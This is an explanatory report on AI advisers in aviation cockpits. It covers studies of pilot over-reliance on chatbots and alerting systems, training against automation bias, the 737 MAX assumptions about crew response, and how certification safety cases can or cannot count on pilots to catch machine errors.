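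Chatbots based on large language models offer explanations in conversation, but only if the pilot asks. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared such a chatbot with LISA, their own alerting system. LISA monitors the flight, compares it with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked. The chatbot was Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with access to aircraft manuals and other aviation documents.

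Twenty-three pilots, many of them private, flew a light aircraft in a consumer flight simulator. The two scenarios recreated real mountain accidents. In the first, the engine gave slightly too little power during take-off, which a pilot could see only on the engine-speed gauge. The right response was to abort the take-off. Every pilot with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided crashing.

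The second scenario required a take-off in extreme heat from a high airport surrounded by mountains. All the pilots with LISA climbed to safety, compared with four of the 11 with the chatbot. Only two of those 11 used the chatbot in this scenario. It gave both of them a wrong flap setting, and both crashed. Many training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly down, but this one did not. The chatbot's answer confirmed an assumption that many pilots already held.

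These results are dramatic, but the study's design does not support general conclusions about chatbots. No group flew without an AI system, so the first scenario cannot show whether the chatbot made pilots perform worse. In the second, nine of the 11 pilots without LISA effectively flew unaided, and five of them crashed. That scenario therefore mostly compared LISA with no help. The scenarios also suited LISA, which draws on accident reports, because they recreated accidents and were easy to solve with the right fact. Today's language models are much more capable than Claude 3 Opus.

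Two findings are likely to hold for other models. Pilots in trouble may not ask for help, particularly if they do not know something is wrong. A fluent answer that matches a pilot's mistaken belief can also remove the doubt that would have led the pilot to check. The experiment did not test whether explanations would have prevented this. If the chatbot had cited the manual page with the correct flap setting, a pilot could have caught the error in seconds, but only by turning to that page.

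### Workload and situation awareness

Better situation awareness is one of the main arguments for explanations, but these experiments give little direct evidence about it.

| Experiment | Trust | Agreement with advice | Decision quality | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Discussed in interviews | High in two scenarios, with or without AI | Worse with recommendations in one scenario | Not measured | Inferred from pilots' comments |
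| Ho and colleagues | Rose with reasons | Rose for safety ratings; no significant change in rankings | No independent standard | No significant change | Not measured |
| Sadler and colleagues | Rose | No significant change | No test with bad advice | Not reported | Not measured |
| Ternus (2024) | No significant change, except on one question | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
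| Arnold and colleagues | Ratings of helpfulness only | Not measured | Far better with alerts than with the chatbot | Not measured | Not measured |

The helpfulness ratings in the last row were also higher when pilots had flown better. Pilots may blame the assistant for a crash or credit it for a safe landing, so these ratings are a poor substitute for measuring the assistant's effect.

The European project JARVIS has collected the missing measurements. DLR (2025) tested the project's digital assistant with 21 commercial pilots in an airliner simulator in September and October 2025. The assistant, developed by Collins Aerospace with Boeing, followed the pilots' conversations with controllers during taxi and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and helped prepare for landing. Each pilot flew three scenarios with the assistant and three without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements,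 recorded their decisions, measured their workload and situation awareness, and asked them about trust.

Neither DLR's announcement nor CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives results, and both describe the analysis as unfinished. The eye-tracking data could be especially useful, because they can show whether pilots with an assistant still look at the instruments that would reveal its mistakes. But comparing flights with and without an assistant tests the assistant as a whole. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to give some pilots the same assistant with the explanations removed.

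Other trials have the same limitation or have published little. FlightGlobal reported that 24 US Air Force test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through safety scenarios with and without an AI copilot, so that researchers could study how it affected workload, decisions and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The results were still pending. DLR (2025) had earlier tested a display that shows which tasks are due and whether the pilot or the assistant should do them, and initially found that the display can support work in the cockpit.

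DLR's *DARWIN*, a page about another European project, makes the stronger claim that flight trials confirmed a digital co-pilot's ability to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. According to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, the first series consisted of four flights in a four-seat light aircraft, with simulated emergencies. Four flights can show that the system works in the air, but they are too few to reliably estimate how much it helps airline crews.

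### When an explanation reduces over-reliance

Research outside aviation has also produced mixed results. In their review, Zhang and colleagues note that explanations often lead people, even experts in the task, to trust a system blindly. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance under certain conditions, but they doubt that real work often meets those conditions. Studies cited in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* link stronger over-reliance to harder tasks and to more elaborate explanations.

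Much of this would make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, as a pilot does when deciding how often to look at an autopilot. A short, specific explanation reduces that effort, while six paragraphs about the model's reasoning increase it, and their length may suggest that someone has already done the thinking. People are most tempted to accept the answer on hard tasks, where checking takes the most effort.

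The explanation also has to include information that lets the pilot spot the particular error. A pilot can tell from the time of a weather report that it is out of date, but cannot learn about traffic at Hanover from a list of the factors that favour it, even if the list is accurate. The more complete the list looks, the less reason the pilot has to check for missing information.

Zhang and colleagues think explanations have had limited success probably because many people do not engage with them. In one experiment they cite, making explanations interactive did not reduce over-reliance. However, most of this research used simple, artificial tasks and participants with no special expertise. Pilots know much more about diversions than a typical participant knows about a laboratory task, so they are more likely to notice an error. In the Hamburg scenario, five of the eight pilots without AI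 support thought of the traffic.

### Alternatives and what they cost in time

Showing the system's confidence adds almost no reading time. In the general experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, it improved reliance more consistently than explanations did. The NASA follow-up suggests how this could work. Pilots looked into alternatives for 74% of aircraft when the planner gave no estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt, about 38% when it estimated a high chance, and about 76% when it estimated a low chance. The estimate seems to have directed their attention to the risky cases.

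This benefit depends on the estimate being right. If the planner wrongly showed a high chance of success, pilots would probably check its recommendation less than if it had shown no figure. In the Hamburg case, software with no traffic data might have shown a high chance of success for Hanover.

Asking pilots to choose before they see the recommendation addresses the problem of reasoning backward from it. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study suggested this themselves. One compared it to a captain asking for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, because a first officer who has heard the captain's preference is likely to agree. In experiments not specific to aviation, this method and similar ones reduced over-reliance, but people disliked using them.

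Having pilots reach their own answer before comparing it with the AI's takes roughly as long as an unaided decision, plus the time to compare. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots with no AI support took about 85 seconds longer to decide than those with recommendations. In the medical emergency, pilots without AI support were about as fast, because they mainly checked the nearest airport. A delay of a minute or two is acceptable for most diversions in cruise, but not for a collision warning.

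Software could instead critique the pilot's plan. The pilot would enter an airport, and the software would respond only if it found a problem, such as a closed runway or too little fuel. This leaves the first assessment to the pilot and adds little work when the plan is sound. Some pilots in the same study wanted a version of this in which the system would suggest criteria they had forgotten. EASA's proposed objective HF-05 requires something similar from a system that detects a poor plan.

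Critiquing software can flag only the problems it has data on. If a pilot had entered Hanover, software without traffic data would have flagged nothing, and the pilot might have taken that as approval, as some pilots did with missing highlights. The display would need to show which checks the software had made. There is also little direct evidence that critiquing works in the cockpit. The pilot who reconsidered when the software did not recommend his preferred airport is encouraging, but he is a single case.

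Continuous support moves much of the work to quieter parts of the flight. This helped when the emergency, such as the heart attack, resembled one the pilot had prepared for. It helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on by the time pilots had dealt with the engine. It helped least when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing nearby and now needed an airport close to their destination.

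A designer could combine these methods and choose between them according to the time available. In the Hamburg closure, the one scenario where the recommendation misled most pilots, they had about an hour and took their time with every version of the software. Asking them to name an airport before showing Hanover would have used very little of that hour.

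## Can training keep pilots able to take over?

To override a system, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, and then fly the aircraft, often by hand. Hand-flying skills last fairly well in pilots who rarely practise them. The thinking they require, such as working out where the aircraft is or which instrument to believe, fades sooner. Training can improve how well people notice and respond to failures, but most experiments have tested this within hours of the training.

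### What lasts and what fades

In a 1971 study, pilots trained to proficiency and then did not fly for four months. Afterwards they could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined whether their skills fade as a result. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging about 17,800 flying hours, flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot did tasks on request but gave no advice. All 16 had practised basic instrument flying thoroughly early in their careers. Only two said they ever switched off both the autopilot and the flight director to stay in practice,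 and none practised navigating without the flight management computer.

The pilots still flew well by hand. During the arrival, switching off automation made no significant difference to how often they strayed from their course, speed or altitude. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 cases.

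Pilots did much worse at navigating by radio beacons instead of the computer. Fifteen still knew how to tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

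The experimenters also introduced three instrument failures, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Number of pilots (of 16) who | Altimeter lagged | Heading was wrong | All airspeeds were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

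Nearly all the pilots noticed each failure, but many did not respond well. All five who did not check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. When the airspeeds were false, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning but only five added thrust. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better, perhaps because that training covers only a few familiar failures.

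The pilots may have noticed so much because they were flying a test, with experimenters sitting behind them. A pilot supervising an autopilot on a routine flight is probably less alert. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the results do not show how much skill they had lost.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. But some pilots may be less attentive whether or not they use automation. The study's sixteen pilots are also too few to measure such correlations precisely, although John Hansman, an air transport researcher at MIT, defended the sample size in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance*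 (2014) on the grounds that realistic simulator studies are so expensive.

Other studies are less reassuring about hand-flying. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for the US airline transport pilot certificate. Casner and colleagues may have found better hand-flying partly because they counted only large deviations, such as an altitude error of more than 300 feet.

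For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots hand-fly an approach using basic instrument readings. Practice predicted fine control better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul crews get the least practice because they make only a few flights a month, so Haslbeck and Hörmann suggest that airlines give them extra training or move them more often between long-haul and short-haul flying.

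Casner and colleagues cautioned that their findings apply only to pilots who had originally mastered hand-flying. Some newer pilots may have had less chance to do so. Mohrmann (2026) reports in *Solving the brittleness problem* that one newer route to an airline licence has reduced flying time in small aircraft from 200 hours to 120.

### Letting trainees experience failures

Telling people that a system can fail does little to make them check it, but letting them see it fail can do more. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults and diagnosed their causes, and participants could check it against other displays. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly.

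Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, examined how far this caution extends. They warned all participants, who were engineering students, that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training.

In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed the first unannounced fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the second unannounced fault, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second group had learned from training. Pilots may not get a second chance after a failure in flight, which is a good reason for them to experience their first one in a simulator.

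The same training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students given this training had learned that the aid could miss a fault, but they did not become more suspicious of its diagnoses.

Receiving a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid seems to help people reject later ones. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The difference is statistically significant but is based on only 11 errors.

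A later experiment with 45 participants also found that the type of failure people experience in training matters. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very likely to accept its wrong diagnoses a week later. Pilots training with an AI adviser would therefore need to experience each important kind of failure, including missing alerts, wrong recommendations and recommendations based on outdated information.

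*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, finds that simple practice does not overcome complacency in either novices or experts. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students still followed wrong advice after seeing the aid fail. Training of this kind can lower the miss rate, but the experiments do not show by how much for airline pilots.

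### Practising for surprise

Pilots often know what will go wrong in a simulator check. A 2018 experiment in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable training prepares them better for surprises. Twenty airline pilots flew a largely unfamiliar light twin-engine aircraft in a simulator for about half an hour.

Both groups of ten pilots practised engine failures during take-off, engine failures in flight, and rudder failures. One group knew in advance what would fail and practised each type several times in a row. The other group knew only that something would fail. The type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing for this group, which took longer to identify problems during practice.

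All the pilots then took off from a new airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Pilots had to land without letting the uneven thrust roll the aircraft out of control at low speed. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in flight.

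The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the failures. The pilots with unpredictable training did better because they managed thrust and speed more effectively, and they said the situation was easier to understand.

Before this test, both groups had faced a different surprise, a false airspeed reading, and neither identified it significantly faster than the other. The unpredictable training helped pilots apply familiar principles to a new combination of failures, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

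Mohrmann argues that airline training should teach pilots to build an explanation from scattered clues when no checklist fits. He points out that decision aids such as FOR-DEC assume the crew can recognise the failure. Stress makes this kind of reasoning harder, so pilots may also need a way to recover their concentration after a shock. In *Startle Effect Management* (2018), Field, Boland and colleagues set out to develop a technique for this and a training session to teach it.

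### How long the benefits last

| Training | Main benefit | Time between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing missed alerts | Fewer missed faults | Same session |
| Experiencing a wrong diagnosis | More checking and fewer wrong diagnoses accepted | Up to about two hours |
| Experiencing either kind of failure | Differences in trust disappeared during the test | One week |
| Unpredictable flying scenarios | More safe landings | Same session |

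In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked more than the other students for the whole two hours. They opened 97% of the information needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. Their reported trust slowly recovered as the aid kept working, but stayed below the other group's.

Airline pilots usually go months between simulator sessions. None of these four experiments shows that the benefits last that long, and the week-long experiment suggests that some effects fade quickly once people use the system again. Airlines could repeat the training often, but to find out how much lasts between sessions, they would need to test pilots just before each one, because a test at the end would show only what they had just learned.

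### Practice on ordinary flights

Pilots also need to practice their skills between simulator sessions. The main US guidance on this is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (Advisory Circular 120-123, 2022). It describes one way for airlines to meet the training rules, but it is not binding. Its central principle is that every pilot should know the aircraft's current and intended paths and be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft" to achieve the intended one.

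The FAA advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly on passenger flights, at least occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. It says the captain should decide when this is suitable, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises against blanket rules, such as never hand-flying at night, and against monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them.

Pilots who hand-fly with the flight director on still follow its instructions, so they get little practice at interpreting the instruments themselves. Casner and colleagues concluded that this kind of hand-flying probably does not keep instrument skills sharp. The FAA recommends practising with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle, including with all three off.

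The FAA recommends that simulator training include unexpected scenarios as well as the required exercises, which pilots may perform well only because they have practised them so often. It suggests having pilots fly a visual approach by hand from 20 miles out, without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from controllers. It also suggests having them practise recovering when the automation is in a state they did not intend. US rules already require airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident.

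European regulators have addressed part of the same problem with evidence-based training, which assesses pilots on general competencies, such as problem solving, as well as set manoeuvres. Mohrmann considers this progress but argues that airlines still judge pilots mainly by how closely they follow procedures.

The FAA lists its circular as active, but permitting hand-flying does not ensure that pilots do it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) found that some pilots avoid it for fear of triggering an alert in the airline's flight data monitoring, which scans recorded flights for unusual events. An airline that wants its pilots to practise therefore has to be careful how it treats the small errors that practice produces. Halldale also cites an analysis at one large airline, where 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder inputs after disconnecting the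 autopilot on approach.

Pilots can also stay in practice by checking the automation's work. When the flight management computer calculates where to begin a descent, the pilot can make a rough estimate and compare the two. When the computer changes course, the pilot can confirm the new course on the chart. This practice, called active monitoring, exercises the navigation skills that were weakest in the 747 experiment.

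Casner and colleagues recommend training, but they question whether people can become better at monitoring a system that rarely fails. People can also start making checks without thinking. In an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, four of the students opened every display they needed to detect the final wrong diagnosis, yet seem to have barely taken in what they saw. Making an estimate before looking at the computer's answer may be a better exercise than reading that answer aloud, because it makes the pilot think about the flight path.

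### What pilots need to learn about an AI system

EASA counts what pilots learn about an AI system beforehand as part of the explanation they have in flight. If pilots already know that a diversion adviser ignores air traffic, for example, the display does not have to explain this during an emergency. This saves reading time, but it works only if pilots remember the limitation at that moment.

In Zhang and colleagues' Hamburg scenario, most pilots who received recommendations overlooked traffic despite a general briefing. Pilots might remember a limitation better after a simulator exercise in which it led to a bad recommendation.

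Under Objective EXP-18 in EASA's concept paper, training and instructions should include procedures for pilots to follow when the system reports low confidence or detects that it is outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, if a diversion adviser withdraws its recommendation because of standing water on the runway, a useful procedure would tell the crew to compare the airports themselves and would state when they could use the adviser again.

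A procedure like this leaves the crew less to work out under pressure. But it starts with a warning from the system, so it cannot help when the system is wrong and shows high confidence. The Berlin experiments suggest that practising with one kind of failure may not prepare pilots for the other. Training would need to include wrong recommendations shown with high confidence as well as those the system flags as doubtful. Manufacturers could supply realistic examples from the errors they find during testing.

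ECA and IFALPA ask for dedicated AI training, with more emphasis on critical thinking, intuition and decision-making under stress. They want pilots to understand a system's limitations well enough to challenge its output. The experiments on failure exposure and surprise support parts of this approach, but none tested training for an AI adviser on an airliner. The participants were either students using a spacecraft simulation or pilots dealing with mechanical failures.

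Pilots' knowledge can also become outdated when the manufacturer updates the model. EASA's proposed ban on learning in service would not prevent this, because retraining a model between versions can move its errors to new situations. Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of a diversion adviser on the same 1,000 cases:

| Version | Errors with old weather reports | Other errors | Total errors |
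|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| New | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Suppose also that pilots have learned to check every recommendation based on an old weather report, and that they catch all the errors in those recommendations. They would miss 20 of the old version's errors and 45 of the new version's, even though the new version makes half as many errors overall. In this invented example, the pilots' training has become less useful because the system has improved in the cases where they learned to distrust it.

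To inform pilots about this change, the manufacturer would have to compare the two versions' errors and tell airlines where the new one does worse, since a list of new features would not include this. It could also rerun the training scenarios to find any in which the system no longer fails as the instructor expects. Airlines would then have to decide whether a written notice was enough or pilots needed to practise with the new version before flying with it. They would also have to update their simulators at the same time as their aircraft, so that crews trained on the version they flew with.

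## Can a safety case count on the pilot to catch the machine's errors?

A safety case is the argument and evidence a manufacturer offers to show that a system is safe enough to approve. In it, the manufacturer can reasonably assume that pilots will catch an error that is obvious, leaves them enough time to act and has a simple remedy, but not that they will catch 999 of every 1,000 wrong recommendations, because it has no practical way to show that they would.

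### How severity sets the permitted probability

Section 25.1309 of the American standards for large aircraft, and the European paragraph with the same number in CS-25, require manufacturers to work out how a system could fail and how bad the effects would be. The worse the effect, the rarer it has to be. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on the American rule, gives these limits:

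| Severity | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

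In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, a particular hazardous failure could therefore occur about once in ten years. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the hazardous or catastrophic limit. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic outcome.

Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will break. For design mistakes in complex systems, the FAA instead accepts that the manufacturer follows a development process that is stricter when the consequences are worse. A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can give wrong answers at a measurable rate even when no part has broken and the developers followed the process. EASA lists the uncertainty of machine learning among the main challenges for its guidance.

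### What a manufacturer gains by relying on the crew

If the crew can deal with a failure, its effect is less severe, so the manufacturer may let it happen more often. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more often by considering a small aircraft without a pilot. A failure that counts as minor because a pilot can handle it may happen once in 1,000 hours. Without the pilot, the same failure might be catastrophic, and the limit for small aircraft would then be once in 10 million hours. In this extreme case, relying on the pilot lets the equipment fail 10,000 times as often.

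Under FAA guidance for airliners, the manufacturer should verify three things before relying on the crew: that the aircraft gives the warning or other indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make this judgement, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all, and should not use crew action to make up for poor design.

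None of these conditions involves a miss rate. The FAA says that numerical estimates of crew error are "not currently considered feasible". This caution is reasonable because the chance of an error varies with the crew's training, fatigue and workload, and a manufacturer could use an optimistic figure to excuse unreliable equipment.

Without a figure for how often pilots miss a failure, a safety analysis can only credit their response in full or not at all. If the failure is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analysis may assume the crew completes the response successfully, in effect setting the miss rate to zero.

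### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

Boeing counted on pilots to correct errors by MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in the two 737 MAX accidents. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. It assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the memorised procedure if the movement continued.

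Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose dropped. But Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could trigger MCAS. In the accidents, that reading also set off the stall warning and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to identify the trim problem among several others.

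The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash. The three crews all responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely turned the trim motor back on once, and the problem returned almost immediately.

Boeing's classification of unintended activation as a major failure meant that it could acceptably occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours. If Boeing had classified it as catastrophic, the company would have had great difficulty justifying a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

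An international panel of aviation authorities criticised the response times behind such assumptions, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) from GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers. Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait at least one second to represent recognising a malfunction, then one to three seconds to represent reacting. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to treat these delays as evidence that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. But test pilots know which malfunction is coming and how to respond, and the panel found no studies that supported the figures.

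The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which came down to four requests:

- Require Boeing, and then the makers of all other US-certified airliners, to recheck any assumption of an immediate and correct response against all the alerts a crew might face. Where needed, they should change the design, procedures or training.
- Tell other countries' regulators about the problem.
- Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write them into the rules.
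- Set standards for systems that help crews find the most important failure among many alerts, and then require such systems.

### What Congress and the regulators changed

Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020. One provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has based realistic assumptions about pilots' response times on test data, analysis or other validation. This ban begins only after the FAA issues related regulations. Another provision, in force since December 2022, requires new types of airliner to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to deal with first, but exempts aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the law passed.

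The FAA said in a 2021 presentation that it would implement all the 737 MAX recommendations together with the new law. Its main revision of section 25.1309, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), tightened the limits on hidden failures and brought the American text closer to the European one. The rule lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from 2019.

The FAA published new guidance with the rule, replacing a version from 1988. The agency asks manufacturers to consider late and missing pilot responses, but it still lets them assume a correct response once they have shown that the failure is recognisable and the workload acceptable.

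European regulators addressed these assumptions more directly. FlightGlobal reported that EASA proposed a structured method for checking what manufacturers assume about crews, including how a crew recognises and diagnoses a failure. GAMA dates the resulting memorandum to 2022. The standards body EUROCAE has also been drafting a report on human considerations in hazard assessments, and its *WG-63 SG-2* page gives a target date of June 2026.

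Better methods still need better data on how long pilots take to respond. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the research for the FAA in *Human Factors Information and Processes* and found little published data. Manufacturers collect some during development but rarely publish it.

### Illustration: an adviser that is wrong once in 10,000 hours

Suppose an AI adviser recommends something hazardous once in 10,000 flight hours, and the only protection is a pilot who notices and rejects the advice. The risk is then:

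hazardous outcomes per hour = hazardous advice per hour × share that pilots miss

The limit for a hazardous outcome is one in 10 million hours. If the system makes one wrong recommendation in every 10,000 hours, pilots could miss no more than one in 1,000 of those recommendations.

| Share that pilots miss | Hazardous outcomes in 10 million hours | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Meets it |
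| 1% | 10 | 10 times too many |
| 10% | 100 | 100 times too many |
| 30% | 300 | 300 times too many |

If pilots missed 30%, the adviser itself would have to be wrong no more than about once in 3 million hours.

Under the existing method, the same adviser could pass or fail depending on how reviewers expect pilots to respond to its bad advice. If reviewers accept that pilots will recognise the bad advice and reject it with little extra work, the effect is classed as minor. The limit is then one error in 1,000 hours, which the adviser easily meets. If they do not accept this, the effect is classed as hazardous, and the adviser is wrong 1,000 times more often than the limit allows.

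A miss rate of 30% is well within the range that experimenters have measured, but a manufacturer cannot simply put one of their figures into the formula. The experiments differ from airline flying, and each miss rate applies to a particular error on a particular display. How often pilots forget to call out an altitude, for example, does not predict how often they will accept the wrong airport.

The two numbers in the formula also affect each other, because pilots tend to check a more reliable system less. Making the adviser ten times more reliable would therefore probably cut the risk by less than a factor of ten.

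Because the calculation cannot predict what pilots will do, it is more useful for working backwards to how often they must catch the machine's errors for the safety case to hold. Reviewers who would accept a general claim that the crew will notice an error might hesitate if the claim specified 999 times out of 1,000.

### Illustration: counting the seconds

A pilot who notices the error must still have time to correct it. Suppose an AI system is flying an aircraft level at 900 feet above the ground and wrongly begins to descend at 1,800 feet per minute, or 30 feet per second. The aircraft will hit the ground in 30 seconds unless the pilot intervenes. An alert sounds once it is 180 feet too low.

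The table adds up the pilot's response time under three sets of assumptions. The first uses the longest reaction time in the flight-test guidance. The second uses the slowest figures from simulator studies in the early 1980s, which Cardosi and colleagues summarise. In those studies, pilots took two or three seconds to detect an urgent alert, five or six to decide what to do, and one or two to start acting. The third uses 35 seconds for recognising and deciding, the time the NTSB allowed the crew of an Airbus A320 that lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds over New York in 2009.

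| Step | Flight-test guidance | Simulator studies | Unfamiliar emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Recognise | 1 s | 3 s | 35 s, including the decision |
| Decide | 3 s, including the action | 6 s | – |
| Act | – | 2 s | 2 s |
| Recover | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| **Total** | **14 s** | **21 s** | **47 s** |
| **Time left out of 30 s** | **16 s** | **9 s** | **None: 17 s too late** |

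The recovery time is based on a moderately firm pull-up. The 35 seconds is also a rough guide, because the NTSB cited no data for it. Still, whether the aircraft survives depends on which assumption is used.

A safety case should also use a response time from the slow end of the range for pilots. If it used the average and left no margin, roughly half the crews could respond too late. In one simulator study of TCAS, the collision avoidance system, pilots took between one and seven seconds to respond to an instruction.

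Design can save some of this time. In a later TCAS study, pilots saw a traffic alert 40 seconds before the instruction and received several instructions during the session. They responded in less than two seconds on average. In another simulator study, an automated function unexpectedly stopped a descent to keep the aircraft from going too fast. Only seven of 16 pilots understood what was happening and slowed down, and they took 18 seconds on average. When the display highlighted the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly.

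A pilot has minutes instead of seconds to check a diversion adviser's recommendation, but the extra time helps only if something makes the pilot doubt the advice, and wrong advice may come with no alert.

### When pilot and machine read the same display

The formula in the first illustration needs the rate at which the pilot misses the machine's errors. A pilot's general record of catching mistakes is a poor substitute, because whatever misled the machine may mislead the pilot too.

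Suppose 90% of the adviser's errors come from poor reasoning about good data, and pilots who check the data miss only 1% of these. The other 10% come from an outdated weather report that also appears on the pilot's weather page. Pilots miss all of these errors because the page shows the same data the adviser used. In total, they miss 10.9% of the adviser's errors, more than 100 times the permitted 0.1%. Even if they caught every reasoning error, they would still miss 10% because of the shared report.

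Under the FAA's guidance for certifying equipment, failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. One of its examples of a common cause is a sensor that feeds several systems. A safety case that relies on the pilot should apply the same reasoning to the pilot's sources of information.

The 737 MAX shows a more damaging kind of dependence. The faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off false warnings that the pilots had to deal with. They were least able to diagnose the error just when it occurred, even though the sensor's false readings had not led them to believe that MCAS was right.

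A second pilot adds less protection than one might expect. If two pilots each miss 10% of errors independently, they will both miss only 1%. But if they read the same display and trust the same adviser, they could both miss close to 10%. In Skitka's experiments, two-person teams followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone.

### Testing whether crews catch the error

Simulator trials with unannounced failures are the most direct evidence for a claim about override. The 737 MAX shows that the simulator must reproduce the cause of the error as well as its effect. To test an AI adviser, experimenters should feed it bad data and let it produce its own recommendation, explanation and confidence figure. If they only type a wrong airport onto the screen, the display may lack the persuasive details of a real error.

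#### How many crews

A crew can be surprised by the error only once, so each crew provides one useful trial. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* crews all catch the error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the manufacturer must test enough crews to bring this chance down to 5%. If one crew misses the error, the manufacturer must test more crews to make the same claim.

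| Miss rate to rule out | Crews needed if none miss | Crews needed if one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 14 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

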